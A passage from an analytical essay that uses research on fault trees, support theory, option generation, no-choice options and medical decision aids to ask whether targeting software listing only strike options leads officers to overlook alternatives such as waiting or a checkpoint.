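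A small change to the wildfire game would make it a much better test of strike-only lists. If each load of water also destroyed a healthy tile, waiting would sometimes be the best move. The AI could narrow the choice of tiles for two groups, only one of which had a "wait" button. The group without the button might still benefit from the AI's advice about where to drop water, but lose more forest overall because they had to drop it somewhere. Without such a test, the wildfire result supports narrowing a list of strikes once someone has decided to strike, but not leaving out the alternatives to striking.

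### When a shorter list helps

Whether a restricted list improves accuracy depends on how often it contains the right answer and how much easier it makes that answer to find. Suppose the list contains the right answer in a share q of cases, and people pick it in a share r of those. If they can't choose anything outside the list, they are right in a share q × r of all cases, so the list helps only if q × r is higher than their accuracy without it.

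People labelling photographs on their own were right 76% of the time. A list that contained the right label 95% of the time would help them if they picked that label more than 80% of the time when it was there, because 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is achievable when the software has removed the most confusing alternatives. But a list that contained the right label only 70% of the time could not help, because even someone who picked it whenever it appeared would be right just 70% of the time.

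Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a non-strike alternative is best for 30% of nominated vehicles. A strike-only list then contains the best response 70% of the time. Better rankings, faster calculations and more accurate damage estimates can raise r, but an officer who chooses only from the list still can't choose the best response more than 70% of the time. If officers instead think of the right alternative and choose it in a third of the cases that need one, the maximum rises to 80%.

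If a non-strike alternative is best for only 1% of vehicles, the ceiling is 99% and the narrow list is probably worth having. This could be true of planned strikes on fixed targets, where staff have already compared the alternatives and nothing has changed since. The 30% figure is more plausible for vans that appear unexpectedly near a friendly checkpoint, but nobody has measured the share for either kind of target.

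This calculation gives every error equal weight, as the photograph studies did. An officer who mistakenly waits may be able to strike ten minutes later, or may lose the van and let its weapons reach the next town, but no one can undo a mistaken strike. If mistaken strikes are usually worse, a list should keep non-strike alternatives even if they are seldom best and including them slightly lowers the share of correct decisions.

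The software in these experiments also left out options only after rating them worse than the ones it kept. The classifier gave "cat" a low score before the software removed it, and the AI agent had rated the faded tiles as worse moves. Nothing on the screens in Maven's public demonstration suggests that the software scored waiting or a checkpoint and found it inferior. The case for narrowing depends on that comparison, so it doesn't apply to options that the software never compared.

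Participants also had an easier task than the officer because none of them had to think of an option that appeared nowhere on the screen. People who chose "Other" picked from the rest of a known list of 16 labels, and wildfire players could see the faded tiles. The officer has to think of the checkpoint without seeing it listed. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by using fault trees, which are diagrams that list the possible causes of a failure, with some of the causes removed.

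## Experiments on possibilities left off a list

In the 1970s psychologists began testing something close to Premise B, the claim that people seldom add options that the screen does not show. They found that people badly underestimate what a list leaves out, and that experience with the subject reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. Most of these experiments, however, used lists that left out possible explanations for a problem, whereas a strike-only list leaves out possible actions. Researchers have studied actions less, and they disagree about how much it matters that people think of only a few possible actions.

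### A car that won't start

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each branch listed specific faults, and a seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided the delays among the branches.

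Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reprinted the instructions in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

Students with the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5 delays in 100, ignition for 14.4, mischief for 5.1 and "all other problems" for 7.8. Someone who sees the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should therefore put 46.8 under "all other problems", but the 29 students who saw that tree put 14 there.

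The table also shows how many delays people would have assigned to "all other problems" if they had completely forgotten the missing branches and divided the 100 delays among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Correct transfer | Complete forgetting | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
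| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 61.1 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 44.1 | 9.7 | 21.5 |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. The second group did slightly better, even though its tree left out the battery, which students with the full tree had blamed more than any other cause.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were, but Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book written for CIA analysts, says the effect was much greater on non-mechanics. The numbers fit Heuer's description better, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing delays to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. But only 13 mechanics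 saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the real gap could be much larger or smaller. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

The "correct" figures in this experiment are other people's guesses, not repair records, so the experiment shows that shortening a list changes people's estimates, but not that the full list made them accurate. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. If that carries over to the van, an officer who sees few innocent explanations listed for its behaviour may think it less likely that there is an innocent explanation at all.

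### Why people miss what is missing

Slovic and colleagues thought people overlooked the missing causes because nothing brought them to mind. Edward Hirt and John Castellan proposed a less worrying explanation in 1988. Many faults could belong to more than one branch, so a person who can't find "ignition system" on the tree may remember a bad electrical connection but count it under "battery".

The 1978 averages allow a rough check of this. When the starting and ignition branches were missing, students raised their estimates for the battery by 64%, the fuel system by 60% and other engine problems by 53%. If they had been refiling electrical faults, the estimate for the battery should have risen much more than the one for the fuel system. The results from the other shortened tree fit Hirt and Castellan's explanation better. With the battery branch missing, the estimate for ignition rose by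 138% and the one for mischief by only 43%, as expected if people count a flat battery as ignition trouble but not as vandalism. Refiling therefore probably explains some of the second result and little of the first.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, proposed a third possible explanation, that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. To distinguish the three explanations, they varied how credible the tree's cover story was and had people produce causes for a fault in a separate task.

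The right remedy depends on which explanation holds. An officer who can't think of the missing possibility needs a prompt. One who assumes that the software lists everything worth considering might only need a label marking the list as incomplete. Refiling would do little harm, because the officer would have thought of the possibility anyway.

### Farmer, aid worker, family

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained fault trees as one case of a more general pattern. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person can think of in its favour. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

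P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose that, for the officer watching the van, "hostile" has a support of 6 and "not hostile" has a support of 2. The officer judges the chance that the driver is hostile to be 6/8, or 75%.

Now suppose somebody unpacks "not hostile", which means splitting a general category into named possibilities. The driver could be a farmer, an aid worker or a parent moving a family. (Assume for simplicity that these cover every innocent driver.) Considered separately, they have supports of 2, 1 and 1. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky set out in 1997 how these levels should relate:

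s(not hostile) ≤ s(farmer or aid worker or family) ≤ s(farmer) + s(aid worker) + s(family)

Naming all three in one description should therefore give them a support between 2 and 4. If it is 3, the judged chance that the driver is hostile falls to 6/9, or 67%, even though the officer has learned nothing new about the van. If the officer assesses each possibility separately and adds up the support, the chance falls to 6/10, or 60%.

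Unpacking the other side has the opposite effect. If the screen splits "hostile" into courier, scout and bomb-maker, the theory predicts that the officer will think hostility more likely. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions. The effect was stronger when the evidence fitted several possibilities at once, as a tarpaulin does when it could be covering rifles, onions or furniture. It was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. But the students in the car experiment were estimating frequencies and still missed most of what the tree left out, so asking an officer about "100 vans like this one" probably wouldn't be enough to remove the effect.

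Doctors make the same kind of error. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with abdominal pain to hospital doctors. One group estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at about 50%. A second group's list named three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together included the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but the second group put their combined chance at about 69%.

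Another of Redelmeier's experiments shows why a more detailed answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Experienced doctors read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. A screen that listed a dozen kinds of innocent driver could likewise make an officer too reluctant to strike.

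Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming unlikely examples of a category can make people judge the category less probable. People thought death from disease less likely when the description named pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis "or any other disease" than when it just mentioned disease. Apparently these examples drew attention away from heart disease and cancer. This contradicts the first inequality above. A prompt asking whether the driver might be a lost tourist or part of a film crew could therefore make an officer more confident that the driver is hostile.

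Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, challenge a different part of the theory. The formula implies that the judged chances of "hostile" and "not hostile" add up to 100%. In their experiments, some such pairs added up to more than 100% and others to less. So when the named examples are plausible, the formula predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts the numbers an officer would give.

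### Who is in the van and what to do about it

Research on fault trees and support theory is relevant to errors like the one US forces made in Kabul in 2021, when they mistook an aid worker for a bomber. Such errors involve overlooked explanations, whereas a strike-only list leaves out possible actions.

Only one account of the driver can be true, so the probabilities of all the accounts must add up to 100 percent. This let Fischhoff and colleagues calculate how much their students had missed. Actions have no such fixed total, because thinking of the checkpoint doesn't make a missile any less available. A figure for "all other actions" therefore can't be used to tell whether the officer thought of the checkpoint.

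Still, an officer who wonders whether the driver is an aid worker may decide to keep watching, even though the screen doesn't list that option. Naming innocent explanations might therefore lead officers to consider some unlisted actions, especially observing longer. It would do much less to make them consider capture when nobody doubts that the driver is hostile.

### Where options come from

Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, spent several years studying how people come up with possible actions, with US Navy funding. Gettys (1983) argued in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* that decision theory may have taken up its questions in the wrong order, because it had mostly studied how people choose among options supplied to them and had paid little attention to how people come up with options. A decision can be the best one within a person's picture of the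 problem and still be poor because the picture is incomplete.

Gettys and colleagues, who published their main results in a 1987 journal article, gave students realistic problems with no set answers. In the "living problem", a Canadian student at the university has too little money to live on, and immigration rules forbid taking a job. Participants listed as many actions as they could think of for the student. In an early experiment, they listed 12 on average, with a range of 2 to 35. The researchers compared these lists with a much longer one pooled from many people and found that individuals rarely thought of every action worth considering. In another experiment, the researchers offered substantial sums of money for better performance, but participants did no better.

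Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, tested whether experts do better at generating options. They asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their own department could keep attracting talented graduate students. The students had no time limit, and most took about an hour and a half. They also had at least another week to add ideas, but added only about two each.

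The 12 graduate students did well, listing an average of 26 different actions each and 180 as a group after the researchers removed duplicates. Ten of them named the action later rated highest, which was to give students more money. The other two missed it, although it was an obvious answer to a problem they faced every day.

This doesn't establish that expertise helped. When the same students tried the living problem, where they had no special knowledge, they still beat a group of 12 undergraduates by about 18 actions to 11. They also averaged five broad kinds of action, compared with about three for the undergraduates. The number of kinds matters more to the officer than the number of actions, because a list of nine strikes offers only one kind of action. The graduate students scored nearly twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Engelmann and Gettys suspect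 that this general ability explains most of the difference, but they did not settle whether expertise had an effect.

At the end, each participant guessed how many reasonable actions were missing from their own list. The median guess was four among the graduate students and five among the undergraduates, although the undergraduates' lists were about seven actions shorter on average. Some of the graduate students' extra actions may have been bad ideas, but the guesses suggest that people with short lists have little sense of how short their lists are. An officer who feels that a list of nine strikes covers the possibilities may be making the same mistake.

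### The first workable option

Gary Klein, another American psychologist, thinks that experts often don't need many options. In the 1980s Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at real fires. The commanders seldom described comparing alternatives. Klein's account of what they did instead, recognition-primed decision-making, goes roughly like this:

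1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind of fire.
2. That recognition brings a typical response to mind.
3. The commander imagines carrying it out and looks for anything that might go wrong.
4. If it would work, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and moves on to another response only if no adjustment would be enough.

In a 1995 study of chess players, Klein and colleagues found that the first move a player thought of was usually much better than a random legal move. If experts' first ideas are generally this good, counting the ideas they miss exaggerates the harm of missing them. A fire commander may save more people by thinking of one sound plan in ten seconds than by spending an hour and a half thinking of 26.

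This is a good answer to Gettys when the expert thinks of the first option, but on a strike-only screen the software supplies it. The officer might have recognized the situation and thought of the checkpoint, but instead starts with nine strikes, any of which would destroy a vehicle. Someone who looks for the first workable option will stop at one of them. Klein's model therefore explains how a competent officer could overlook the checkpoint without being careless or trusting the software too much.

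Klein's argument also depends on what experience has taught the expert. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying errors in judgement, agreed that expert intuition can be trusted only when the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders can watch what their decisions do to the fire. A targeting officer soon sees whether the missile hit, but will seldom find out whether stopping the van would have gone better. Years of such feedback could make the officer excellent at choosing strikes without teaching them when not to strike.

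The chess study applies more narrowly because, as Gettys points out, the rules of chess fix the starting position, the goal and every legal move. His contrasting example is a naval task force commander after a surprise attack, who may not know the extent of the damage, what goal is still achievable or what forces remain. The van case falls between the two. The officer knows where the van is and has a clear set of strikes, but may not have decided whether the goal is to destroy it, keep its cargo out of the next town or learn where it is going.

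### From mechanics to officers

Trained officers probably resemble the mechanics more than the students. They know that roadblocks and capture exist, and many will have used them, which should help them notice what the screen omits. But the mechanics' 41% measures how much of a total people moved to another category, so it doesn't estimate how often an officer would think of the checkpoint. The mechanics also had no deadline, a warning that the list was incomplete and a place to put whatever was missing. The officer may have 72 seconds, no such warning and nowhere to put a missing option, but needs to think of only one suitable alternative, not all of them.

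The two graduate students who missed the highest-rated action are closer to what Premise B requires. They were 17% of the group, close to the invented 20% of officers in the opening calculation who fail to think of a suitable alternative. This makes the invented figure look less extreme, but a result from 12 students thinking about recruitment can't establish the rate for officers deciding about vans.

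Officers also seldom work alone. Each graduate student thought of only about 14% of the actions that the group produced, so several people can think of far more actions than one person can. A staff that includes a former infantry officer may well think of the checkpoint. But the 12 students worked separately before Engelmann and Gettys pooled their answers. Staff officers who all start from the same list of nine strikes might have less varied ideas, and in a fast engagement perhaps nobody will ask them.

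None of these experiments matches the officer's situation. The people given incomplete fault trees were judging causes, and Gettys's participants were thinking of actions without a list to start from. The evidence makes Premise B plausible for some officers, but finding out how many would require comparing officers who have seen the nine strikes with officers who haven't.

The failure of cash incentives suggests that telling officers to think harder wouldn't do much to help them come up with the missing option. Putting that option on the screen may be easier, if people choose it once they see it.

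## Experiments on adding an option to choose nothing

A no-choice option is an explicit entry, such as "none of these" at the bottom of a list, that lets someone take none of the alternatives. People who pick it either refuse for good or defer the decision. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied both responses since the early 1990s, mostly by asking people what they would buy. Reminding people of what else they could do with their money makes them buy less, though the effect is much smaller than the first experiments suggested. Some other well-known results have held up poorly.

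Most of these experiments let every participant decline and varied the products or the wording, rather than comparing a menu that has a no-choice option with one that lacks it. There is therefore less direct evidence on the effect of adding "none of these" to an officer's list of nine strikes than the number of studies suggests.

### When a second good option stops people choosing

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, reported that adding a good option can make people more likely to put off choosing. In one of their problems, people considered renting an apartment and could wait instead. More of them waited when there was a second apartment with a different rent and distance from campus. In standard economic theory, this shouldn't happen, because someone who would rather rent the first apartment than wait has no reason to wait when a second is also available. Tversky and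 Shafir thought that people put off the choice to escape the conflict between the two apartments' advantages.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested this with more products. In the first study, 190 marketing students imagined shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. They could buy, collect more information or look for other brands, but the products on offer might be gone if they looked elsewhere. These are the averages across the four products:

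| What the students saw | Buy | Collect more information | Look for other brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractive product | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| Two equally attractive products | 48% | 9% | 43% |
| One attractive and one inferior product | 73% | 8% | 18% |

Adding a second good product cut purchases by 11 percentage points, while adding a bad one raised them by about 14. It made little difference whether the two good products differed on two features or four, so Dhar concluded that people defer a choice when the options are close in overall attractiveness, not when they involve many trade-offs. In another study, 30 students thought aloud while choosing. Those who deferred between two equally good products had voiced about as many favourable thoughts about each, while those who bought had clearly favoured one.

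If officers behaved like these students, a screen of nine similar strikes would prompt some of them to look for another way to stop the van. A ranked list with one clear winner would discourage them from looking. The weak strikes lower down would make the top one feel like an easy decision, even though they are no reason to prefer it to the checkpoint.

However, *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) casts doubt on the claim that people defer more when they face a trade-off between two options than when they see one option or a pair with a clear winner. It reports 40 replications and variations of this research, with 26,703 participants in total. Itamar Simonson had co-supervised Dhar's doctoral work, so the challenge didn't come from a rival research group. *Single Option Aversion* (Mochon, 2013) had already reported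 an effect in the opposite direction. Some people who would buy a Sony DVD player when another model was available wouldn't buy it when it was the only one, because a lone option made them want to search for more.

Given the size of the replications, designers shouldn't count on a list of many similar strikes to make an officer stop and think. This research also offers little reliable support for the fear that having one clearly better strike at the top of the list discourages officers from holding fire.

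### From "which" to "whether"

In 2003, Dhar and Simonson compared menus with and without a no-choice option. They proposed that adding the option draws more people away from some products than from others, especially from compromise products, which are average on everything. Their reasoning was that unsure people pick the safe middle when they have to choose, but would rather pick nothing. Evangelidis later ran nine replications of their studies, with the hypotheses registered in advance. The results supported only some of the hypotheses, and the no-choice option didn't systematically draw people away from any particular kind of product. So if a designer adds a "hold" button to the nine strikes, we can't predict from this research which strikes it would replace, or assume that it would replace the most dangerous ones.

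Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that a no-choice option can matter even if nobody selects it, because it leads people to ask whether any of the options is good enough instead of only comparing them to find the best one. This is the closest consumer research comes to the difference between asking which target to strike and asking whether to strike.

An invented example shows how much asking the second question could change an officer's judgment. Suppose three possible strikes on the van have a 12%, 8% and 5% chance of killing a bystander. An officer who compares them will probably find the third fairly careful, since it is less than half as risky as the first. But to decide whether any of them is good enough, the officer needs a separate standard. If that standard allows no more than a 1% risk for a van near a friendly checkpoint, all three fail.

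If Parker and Schrift are right, how often officers press a hold button is a poor measure of its effect. An officer might see the button, check the best strike against a standard, and still go ahead with the strike. The button would have changed how the officer decided, but the log would show it as unused.

The standard for a "good enough" strike matters at least as much as the button for choosing nothing, though. If "good enough" just means lawful, most or all of the nine strikes may pass, and asking whether any is good enough brings the officer no closer to the checkpoint option. Shoppers usually have a rough idea of what would make a laptop not worth buying, but unless a commander has supplied one, an officer may have no comparable idea of what would make a lawful strike not worth carrying out.

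*Decide To Defer* (2023), a small study of 45 people, fits the idea that people compare options with a minimum standard. Participants deferred more when the options were poor overall and when they were similar to one another, but poor quality was the stronger predictor. How often people deferred also varied a lot, with 28 deferring less than about a fifth of the time and the other 17 more often. A hold button might also matter a lot to some officers and hardly at all to others, and an average across a headquarters would not show that difference.

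The order of the questions may also matter. Dhar and Nowlis (2004), in *To buy or not to buy*, distinguish two procedures. In the first, people choose from a menu that lists "no choice" beside the products. In the second, they are asked whether they want to buy before they select a product. Most earlier research had used the menu. An officer who has to answer "strike or not?" before seeing any weapons is following the second procedure, so findings from menus may not apply.

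### "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases"

The opportunity cost of a purchase is what the buyer gives up by making it. Economists often assume that people consider this cost without being reminded. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked 150 students to imagine that they could buy a film they wanted on DVD for $14.99. Half could choose between buying it and "not buy". For the other half, the second option was "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases". This wording added no information, since people already know that they keep the money they don't spend. Yet only 55% of the students who saw it would buy the DVD, compared with 75% of those who saw "not buy".

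The DVD experiment is a good test of the difference between a reject button and a described alternative. "Not buy" resembles "reject strike", and "keep the money for other purchases" resembles "keep the drone on the van". An officer who rejects a strike can keep watching the van, but the DVD result suggests that some officers would not choose to do so unless the screen described that option.

Thinking harder didn't remove the neglect. In one experiment, 235 students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 one, and some first listed every advantage and disadvantage they could think of. Adding the words "leaving you $300 in cash" to the cheaper stereo raised its share from 66% to 87% among those who simply chose, and from 70% to 86% among those who made lists. Only 13% of the list-makers mentioned anything else they could buy when they didn't see the reminder, compared with 30% when they did.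 This fits with the failure of cash incentives in Gettys's experiments.

But the reminder didn't always lead people to choose nothing. Frederick and colleagues also offered 196 people two iPods, one $100 cheaper than the other, and the option of buying neither. Mentioning the $100 raised the cheaper model's share among buyers from 37% to 73%, but about half the participants declined both iPods with or without the reminder. An officer reminded that missiles are scarce might switch to artillery shells without considering the checkpoint. To affect the decision whether to strike, the reminder probably has to be about what the officer would give up by any strike, such as a prisoner or the chance to find out where the van is going.

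The alternative named in the reminder also matters. In a further experiment, far fewer people chose to save the $300 when the researchers suggested spending it on a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. A screen that offered an officer one unappealing alternative, such as a checkpoint two hours away, might make the strikes look better.

### A smaller effect in later studies

Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments totalling 14,005 observations. They found an average effect of d = 0.22, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Effects in the original experiments were between 0.45 and 0.85. The combined data also showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak or contrary results were less likely to be published. Without the original experiments, the average fell to 0.16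 and the signs of bias disappeared.

The same results are easier to apply to the DVD when expressed as odds. When 75% of people buy it, the odds of buying are 3 to 1. The average reminder divides the odds by 1.48, or by 1.34 excluding the original experiments. That gives odds of about 2.0 or 2.2 to 1, so 67% to 69% of people would still buy. The average reminder would change the decisions of six to eight people in a hundred, compared with 20 in the first study.

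If the same held for strikes, a better label on the reject button would change a modest share of decisions. That could still be a lot of strikes in a campaign with 13,000 targets, and changing a label takes almost no effort. An entry for the checkpoint with a time and a risk estimate might change more decisions, because it would give the officer new information, but none of these experiments measures how many more.

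Almost all the choices in the meta-analysis were hypothetical, and more than half of the experiments were about consumer goods. One of the others was closer to the officer's job, because the money belonged to someone else and other people's health was at stake. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked members of the Swedish public and international experts on health priorities to act as policymakers. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a health programme after a reminder that the money could go to other programmes. But a second, unpublished study by the same researchers, on more specific rationing decisions in health care, found no effect.

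Officers may also need the reminder less than shoppers do. Frederick and colleagues expected people on tight budgets to notice opportunity costs unprompted, and an officer with a drone that three other units want is in a similar position. However, one study in the meta-analysis found the same neglect among poor people. Scarcity might also lead the officer to think of the wrong opportunity cost. If other units are waiting for the drone, the officer has a reason to finish with the van quickly, and a strike is usually quicker than another hour of watching.

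### Waiting to learn and waiting to avoid choosing

A hold button could encourage officers to defer when they shouldn't. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports experiments in which people put off decisions more when the decisions seemed important, even when the delay cost them money. Few decisions are more important than whether to kill someone, so an officer might press "hold" because the decision feels grave, whether or not waiting would help. Dhar also cites research by Jonathan Baron and colleagues in which people preferred bad consequences from inaction to bad consequences from action, partly because inaction let them avoid responsibility and regret.

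Laurence Alison and Neil Shortland, psychologists who study emergency commanders and soldiers, call the harmful form of this "decision inertia". A commander faces several options that all look bad, goes over them repeatedly without learning anything new, and acts too late or not at all. In the van example, the officer could still be comparing the missile with the checkpoint when the weapons reach the next town. Their work suggests that this can happen to experienced professionals too.

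In one of Dhar's studies, students who put off choosing between two equally good products had voiced more thoughts than those who bought one, an average of about 5.2 compared with 4.2. In another, students who first rated how each feature affected their preference were 17 percentage points more likely to choose neither product, even though the ratings gave them no new facts. Carefully reviewing nine strikes might likewise lead an officer to delay without making them think of an alternative to striking.

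Two officers may press the same hold button for different reasons. One expects the van to stop for fuel in six minutes, when the drone's camera should be able to see under the tarpaulin, and will let it go if the load is bread. This officer can name what the delay might reveal, when it will do so and how the answer would change the decision, though whether waiting is right still depends on how likely the van is to escape in those six minutes. The other officer can't decide between the missile and the shells and can't name anything the delay might reveal, so every minute adds to the risk of losing the van without helping the decision.

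Dhar's questionnaire partly separated these motives by offering two ways to defer. When a second good product appeared, the share of students who wanted to look for other brands rose from 28% to 43%, but the share who wanted more information fell from 13% to 9%. A single "none of these" entry would have combined the two and made it seem that the second product had led more students to want to learn more. But some of the students who said they would look for other brands may simply have been unable to decide.

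### Declining a DVD and letting a van go

A shopper who declines a DVD still has $14.99 and can usually buy the film next week. An officer who lets the van go may not get another chance to stop it, and its weapons may kill people by the evening. An experiment in which declining is safe can't establish how readily people would decline when doing so is dangerous. Fear of what the van might do could make a hold button almost useless, or the gravity of killing could make officers press it too often.

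Also, none of the shopping experiments included a boss who wanted the participants to buy. An officer answers to a commander, and in an army that punishes hesitation, as Talbert warns, the officer could notice the hold button, think holding is the better choice and still strike.

A drop in purchases also doesn't mean that people chose better. Frederick and colleagues point out that people rarely regret paying for the better product, so a reminder about money might lead some of them to skip something they would have enjoyed. Similarly, a label that reduced strikes by seven in a hundred would support the first half of Premise C, that officers would choose some of the missing options, but not the second half, that the results would be better. Testing the second half requires decisions in which doing nothing can kill and someone later records what happened. Medicine has many such decisions, and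 doctors have long offered waiting as a treatment plan to some patients.

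## Medical decision aids that list watchful waiting

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for a medical decision, with the benefits and harms of each. Many include the option of not treating the condition for now. In more than 200 randomised trials, these aids have reliably left people better informed. Their effect on how many people decline or delay treatment varies with the medical decision, and researchers have seldom tested the waiting option separately from the rest of the aid.

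### Two ways of not treating now

Watchful waiting usually means leaving a disease alone and treating symptoms if they appear. In cancer care, doctors mostly suggest it to people who will probably die of something else first, and they don't plan to attempt a cure later. Active surveillance keeps curative treatment available. *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information* (Bell, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for low-risk prostate cancer: doctors repeat blood tests, scans and biopsies, and offer surgery or radiotherapy if the disease progresses.

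In the van example, watchful waiting is like holding fire and responding only if the van causes trouble, while active surveillance is like keeping the drone overhead with a missile ready. Active surveillance takes more effort and only makes sense if the later treatment will still work. In *Interventions that Facilitate Shared Decision-Making in Cancers with Active Surveillance*, Collée, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) warn that a tumour may become inoperable in the meantime, and that some patients feel they are living with untreated cancer.

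### Fifteen years of not operating

The best evidence that waiting deserves a place on the list for prostate cancer comes from ProtecT, a British trial. Between 1999 and 2009, doctors gave 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 a blood test for PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Of the men whose cancer appeared confined to the prostate, 1,643 agreed to let chance decide their treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, report what had happened to them after a median of 15 years:

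| | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Developed metastases | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Disease progressed, including metastases | 141 (25.9%) | 58 (10.5%) | 60 (11.0%) |

Monitoring led to about 47 more cases of metastatic cancer per thousand men than surgery did. The monitoring group also had nine more deaths from prostate cancer per thousand, but chance could easily explain a difference that small. With so few deaths, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from surgery. Its estimates are compatible with surgery cutting the death rate by 69% or raising it by 39%. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* rightly cautions that finding no difference in deaths doesn't prove the treatments equivalent.

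According to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*, surgery harmed sexual function and bladder control more than monitoring did, and radiotherapy did more harm to sexual and bowel function. Men could reasonably disagree about whether avoiding these effects is worth a higher chance of metastases.

"Active monitoring" was less intensive than today's active surveillance, since it relied mainly on PSA tests. Doctors measured PSA every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of at least 50% within a year triggered a review, as did any concern from the patient or doctor. By the end, 61% of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy. ProtecT therefore compared treating now with treating later if necessary, and its results provide little evidence about never treating. Many of the early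 switches to treatment happened without evidence that the cancer had progressed, which Hamdy and colleagues attribute to anxiety among patients or their doctors. About a quarter of the monitored men were alive at the end without having had any treatment for the cancer.

The result doesn't extend to every prostate cancer. Hamdy and colleagues contrast it with a Scandinavian trial of men with symptoms, half of whom had signs of disease outside the prostate. Those who had surgery did consistently better than those assigned to watchful waiting, who weren't under active surveillance. Waiting can be right for one group and wrong for another with the same diagnosis. It should be listed so that somebody compares it with treatment, whether or not people should usually choose it.

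### What the standard requires

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) date from 2003. Stacey and Volk (2021) write in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* that decision aids were by then known to change what patients chose. For example, fewer patients had hysterectomies or operations for slipped discs when they knew about nonsurgical options. This meant a biased aid could do harm, so more than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers from 14 countries agreed on criteria for a good one.

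According to *'What happens if I do nothing?'* (Hoffmann, Beckhaus and Del Mar, 2021), the IPDAS criteria include describing the option of no active intervention and its outcomes. The shorter list of minimum requirements, reproduced in *Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making*, is more general and requires an aid to describe the available options and the good and bad features of each. To be certified, an aid must also show those features "in equal detail", with similar fonts and statistics.

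The equal-detail rule is the harder one for targeting software to meet. A "none of these" button below the nine strikes would list the option of not striking but break this rule, because it would give no details about that option.

Medical aids don't always meet the standard either. Hoffmann and colleagues examined 471 of them and found that 270, or 57%, explicitly listed no active intervention as an option. Leaving it out made sense for most of the others, such as an aid comparing two ways of giving birth. Only 15 omitted it when they could have included it. Missing numbers were a bigger problem, since 77 of the 176 aids that could reasonably have quantified what happens without treatment didn't.

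The wording was often vague as well. Of the 270 aids, 206 described the option as not having the treatment, much like "not buy" in the DVD experiment, and 42 called it watchful waiting. In *Patient decision aids*, Gheondea-Eladi (2019) looked at 20 aids in more detail and found that several grouped different options under "do not take" or "do not do". A patient reading one of those might not realise that refusing a drug today and coming back in three months is different from refusing it for good.

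### What 209 trials found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is the latest edition of a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It includes 209 trials, which covered 71 different decisions and had 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of guidelines or nothing extra.

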